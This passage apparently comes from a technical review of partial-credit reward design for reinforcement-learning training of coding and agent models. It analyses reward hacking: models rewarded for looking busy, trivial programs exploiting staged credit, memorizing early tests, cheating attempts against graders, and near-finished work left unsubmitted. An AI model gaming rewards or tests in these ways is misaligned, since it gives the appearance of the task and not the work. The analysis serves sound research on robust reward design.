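Partial credit can give failed rollouts different rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation removes any information about how large those rewards are. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and one earns 0.1 in partial credit while the others earn 0, that rollout scores 2.65, the same as a complete success among seven failures. A reward of 0.001 would have practically the same effect. In the corridor, a designer could make a bonus harmless by keeping it below the break-even point, but that doesn't work in a failing group because there is no other reward to outweigh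 the bonus. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu Wang in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed because the partial credit in failing groups didn't match the task.

### Bonuses for looking busy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using roughly 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from GitHub projects. The agent typed commands in an isolated container, and at first it earned a reward only if the project's tests passed. Within 30 training steps, its output had shrunk to about four tokens (words or parts of words), far too short to fix anything.

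Verma then revised the training set-up five times. Some changes slowed the narrowing of the model's behaviour. The fourth version also added bonuses for actions such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of code changes). Groups no longer consisted entirely of zero rewards, and the run had its first stable reward signal. The sixth version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but the model fixed essentially no more bugs than at the start. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

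According to Verma, the bonuses rewarded activity instead of repair, so the model made more edits, test runs and diffs without fixing the bugs. The reward figures support part of this explanation. At the end of training, the average reward was about 0.181 and the highest about 0.37. Even if every rollout that passed a test had earned the highest reward, those rollouts would have supplied only a tenth of the average, so nearly all of the rest must have come from the bonuses.

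However, the average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and had fallen slightly by the end of the run. It should have risen if the model was steadily getting better at collecting bonuses. The model may have learned the busy behaviour in the first few steps, or it may have learned very little from the bonuses.

Verma also blames the size of the model, the small number of tasks, and a reward that didn't identify which of about ten turns had mattered. The fourth version changed both the reward and how the algorithm averages its errors, and no run used better-aimed partial credit. The case therefore shows that a model can fail to learn even when its groups no longer score all zeros, but not how much of the failure was due to the bonuses.

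*SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines credit for activity with credit for results. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests it passes. The stages correspond to common earlier failures in the model's programs, such as crashing or printing nothing.

Under this reward, a one-line program that prints "hello" earns at least 0.6. Suppose a serious attempt passes every test with probability $q$ and otherwise crashes, which earns 0.2. Its expected reward is $0.2 + 0.8q$, which is more than 0.6 only if over half of such attempts succeed. A model that succeeds less often would earn more by printing "hello". If its failed attempts ran and printed a wrong answer instead of crashing, they would also earn at least 0.6, and the model would lose nothing by trying. The incentive to give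 up is therefore strongest when programs often crash, which is one of the problems the stages address.

### Why easy tests can outvote hard ones

Passing some of the tests is better evidence of a working program than printing output. Programming-contest problems often have dozens of tests, so the fraction passed is a natural form of partial credit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that it can do worse than no partial credit at all. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who had a language model write reward functions.)

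Most tests are easy, so partial credit can favor a program that fails the hard ones. In one large collection, 53% of the problems had more than 90% easy tests, meaning tests that the model's programs passed over 80% of the time before training. Suppose a problem has 95 easy tests and 5 hard ones, and the average program in the group passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a reward of 0.90. Program A passes all the easy tests and no hard ones, so it earns 0.95. Program B uses the method that the hard tests require and passes all five, but a small mistake makes it fail ten easy tests. It earns 0.90, which is only average, so training reinforces A but not B.

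Wang and colleagues call this *cardinality bias*, because the easy tests dominate by sheer number. Their method, VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}.$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The number α determines how strongly the weights favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

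Even without the extra preference for hard tests (α = 0), the correction reverses the ranking in the example. Each easy test counts for about 1/95 and each hard one for about 1/5, so program A scores 1, while B scores 85/95 + 1, or about 1.89. VeRPO recalculates the weights from each new group of rollouts, so a test's weight falls as the model learns to pass it.

VeRPO also rewards a program for passing every test, and this reward shrinks with each extra attempt the model needs. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,400 contest problems. It could try each problem up to four times and saw the test results after each attempt. These are the percentages of problems it solved on three benchmarks:

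| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 31.6 | 30.5 | 43.3 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.4 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 37.6 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| Weighted tests plus full-pass reward (VeRPO) | 40.4 | 33.1 | 45.7 |

Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by 3.1 percentage points when the model had up to four attempts and by 1.3 when it had only one. With the all-or-nothing reward, 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training. Using the plain fraction as the reward also greatly reduced the number of such groups, but it lowered the score on two of the three benchmarks in the table, so a frequent learning signal was not enough to ensure better scores.

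Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.8-point gain on Codeforces. VeRPO without its partial credit scored 34.7, about 3 points above the all-or-nothing reward, so other differences between the methods also mattered, such as VeRPO's preference for solutions that take fewer attempts. The plain fraction combined with VeRPO's full-pass reward scored between 35 and 36. This suggests that a full-pass reward removes most of the harm the plain fraction does, and that most of the benefit of partial credit comes from VeRPO's weights.

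### Counting tests up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, use another correction. They run a problem's tests in order and count only those the program passes before its first failure. A program that passes $k$ of $n$ tests this way earns

$$R = (k/n)^2.$$

Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes later tests worth more. Going from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to the reward, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Fu and colleagues want to discourage programs that do well only on the early tests. For example, a program that memorized the answers to the first 3 of 16 tests would earn 0.19 from the plain fraction but 0.035 from the squared one.

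This protection disappears in some groups because the method uses GRPO's usual scoring. If the other seven programs fail the first test, the memorizing program scores 2.65 whether its reward is 0.19 or, after squaring, 0.035. Squaring helps only if another program in the group has passed more tests.

They compared three rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same training problems each time. The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench:

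| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All or nothing | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| $k/n$ | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| $(k/n)^2$ | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The two editions contain 167 and 175 problems, so the plain fraction gained the equivalent of seven or eight problems over the all-or-nothing reward. Squaring the fraction gained another three or four. Each score is an average over 16 test runs, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training.

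The plain fraction helped here but hurt on Codeforces in the VeRPO study. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues stop counting at the first failure, so a program gets no credit for any tests it passes after that. Passing easy tests therefore makes up less easily for failing hard ones. For example, if a program fails 5 of 100 tests and their order is unrelated to difficulty, it passes 95% of the tests, but on average only about 16 of them come before the first failure. A program that fails just one test averages about 50.

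A drawback of the rule is that it makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. A program that fails only the first of 100 tests gets a reward of 0, while one that fails only the last gets 0.99 before squaring.

Another possible reason is that the two models learned very different amounts from the all-or-nothing reward. That reward hardly improved the model in RefineRL, which left plenty of room for partial credit to help, but it raised the Codeforces score from 22.7 to 31.6 in the VeRPO study. Neither study tested these explanations.

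### Partial credit that stays in the final reward

The fraction of tests passed measures only the finished program. Hu and colleagues built tasks in which a grading program can also measure progress along the way. For one type of task, the grading program generates correct records of a retailer's customers, products and sales, and keeps them hidden. It then writes the records to files and damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Since the grading program has the correct records, it can grade the agent's files after every turn.

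The grade is a potential Φ between 0 and 1. It is a weighted sum of several checks, such as whether the main sales table is correct, whether the tables link up properly and whether the totals are right. The weights add up to 1. Some checks depend on others, and a check's score can't exceed the lowest score among its prerequisites, so it earns nothing if any of them scores 0. Suppose the totals depend on the sales table, which has a weight of 0.3 and is half right. If the totals have a weight of 0.2 and look perfect, they still count as only half right, and the two checks contribute 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

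The reward for a rollout is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if it passes} \\ \lambda\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if it fails,}\end{cases}$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the agent's files and λ is 0.25. During training, each turn earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, and these changes add up to the final 0.25Φ. The agent loses credit if it destroys finished work, and it can't earn more by waiting near the goal.

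Potential-based shaping requires setting the final potential to zero, but that would cancel the 0.25Φ and again give all failed rollouts of a task the same total. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and acknowledge that this changes the objective.

A test of whether the potential distinguishes between failures used 24 groups of eight rollouts on the retail task, half from an untrained model with 27 billion parameters and half from a trained one. None of the 192 rollouts passed. Every group would have been wasted under the pass reward, because all its rollouts would have scored the same, but the potential differed within all 24. One rollout built a complete database (Φ = 1) but failed because it ran out of space before submitting it.

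Since Φ is the only reward in a failing group, an agent would quickly learn to raise it without doing the work if it could. Before using a task, Hu and colleagues try 14 ways of cheating on it, including empty output, copies of the input, hard-coded answers and attempts to find the hidden records. Φ must be 0 for each. They also check that Φ rises along a known correct solution and falls when somebody damages finished work. The agent can't see the program that computes Φ or the one that decides whether it passes. The two programs share no code, so an error in one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

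These safeguards are much stronger than those in most hand-written rewards, but they cover only the kinds of cheating the designers thought of. A model makes thousands of attempts during training and may find others.

### What the ablation measured

Hu and colleagues trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards. They tested each version on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts per task. The benchmark grades each attempt between 0 and 1.

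| Reward | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Tasks fully solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Pass only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Pass plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Pass plus Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

Rewarding changes in Φ raised the mean score from 0.25 to 0.29, while the sparse reward didn't improve it. But the mean score includes partial credit, so a model trained to get further on tasks it can't finish would score higher even without finishing any more of them. Hu and colleagues argue that any such distortion would be visible because all their results are strict pass rates, but the mean score isn't a strict pass rate. The difference in full solutions is a single task, which could easily be chance because there was only one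 training run for each reward.

The saving in computing time is larger. Each training step used eight groups in which the rollouts had different rewards, and the program discarded the rest. With the sparse reward, it had to generate many more groups to find eight, so each step took nearly twice as long.

Rewarding the agent for Φ itself at every turn gave the same mean score, but the rollouts were longer, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. Each turn received credit only for the state of the files at that moment, so a turn that did nothing to nearly finished files scored well. This resembles waiting near the goal in the corridor, although here the agent isn't adding up future rewards. This version differs from the main one in both what it rewards and how it assigns credit to earlier turns, so the comparison can't show which difference made the rollouts longer.

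Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring a turn when the agent is rewarded for changes in Φ. The first compares each turn with the average for the whole rollout, so late turns score poorly because they have less progress ahead of them. The second avoids this by comparing each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts. It raised the mean score only from 0.28 to 0.29, but it raised the mean of the best scores from 0.35 to 0.40.

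### When almost finishing pays better than passing

Any rollout that passes earns 1.25 and any that fails earns at most 0.25, so the reward always ranks a success above a failure. But it can still wrongly rank a policy that never passes above one that sometimes does. For example, a cautious policy that never passes but always reaches Φ = 0.9 earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 per attempt. A bold policy that passes with probability $p$ and otherwise gets Φ = 0 earns 1.25$p$ on average. The cautious policy earns more whenever $p$ is below 0.18, which includes a bold policy that passes one time in six.

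Hu and colleagues derive a general limit. If one policy passes with probability $p_1$ and a better one with probability $p_2$, the reward can favour the worse policy only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1 - p_1)}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is at most 0.2 when λ = 0.25. The example comes close to this limit. It would reach it if the cautious policy had a potential of 1 without ever passing, which is possible if the agent completes the work and never submits it. If the worse policy already passes half the time, the limit falls to 0.1. The gap also narrows if the bold policy makes progress when it fails. With an average potential of 0.5 in its failures, it needs to pass only about 9% of the time to earn more than the cautious one.

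A policy that always passes has the highest possible reward, so the problem would disappear if training could produce one. But the untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved only 3.2% of the training tasks, well within the range where the wrong policy can earn more reward. Similarly, the brick-stacking arm could get a guaranteed reward by holding the brick or an uncertain one by letting go.

The limit applies to expected reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the cautious policy even when the bold one has the higher expected reward. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four follow the cautious policy and four follow the bold one, which passes 20% of the time. The bold policy's expected reward is 0.25, and the cautious policy's is 0.225. In 41% of groups, none of the four bold rollouts passes, so each cautious rollout scores +1 and each bold one −1.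 In another 41%, exactly one bold rollout passes, and each cautious rollout scores only −0.11. Averaged over all possible groups, the cautious policy gets the higher score.

In groups like these, the bold policy has to pass about 31% of the time before training favours it. A smaller weight on partial credit helps much less than the expected rewards suggest:

| Weight λ | Break-even pass rate by expected reward | Break-even with division by the standard deviation |
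|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 26% |

Reducing the weight to a fifth barely changes the result because the weight makes no difference in groups where every rollout fails. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation brings the break-even points back to 18% and 4%. VeRPO leaves out the division, and when Wang and colleagues put it back, the Codeforces score fell from about 40 to 38. Hu and colleagues mention only the subtraction in their training recipe, so the lower figures may apply to their runs, although their analysis of failing groups assumes the division. Without the division, however, a smaller weight also weakens the signal from groups where every rollout fails.
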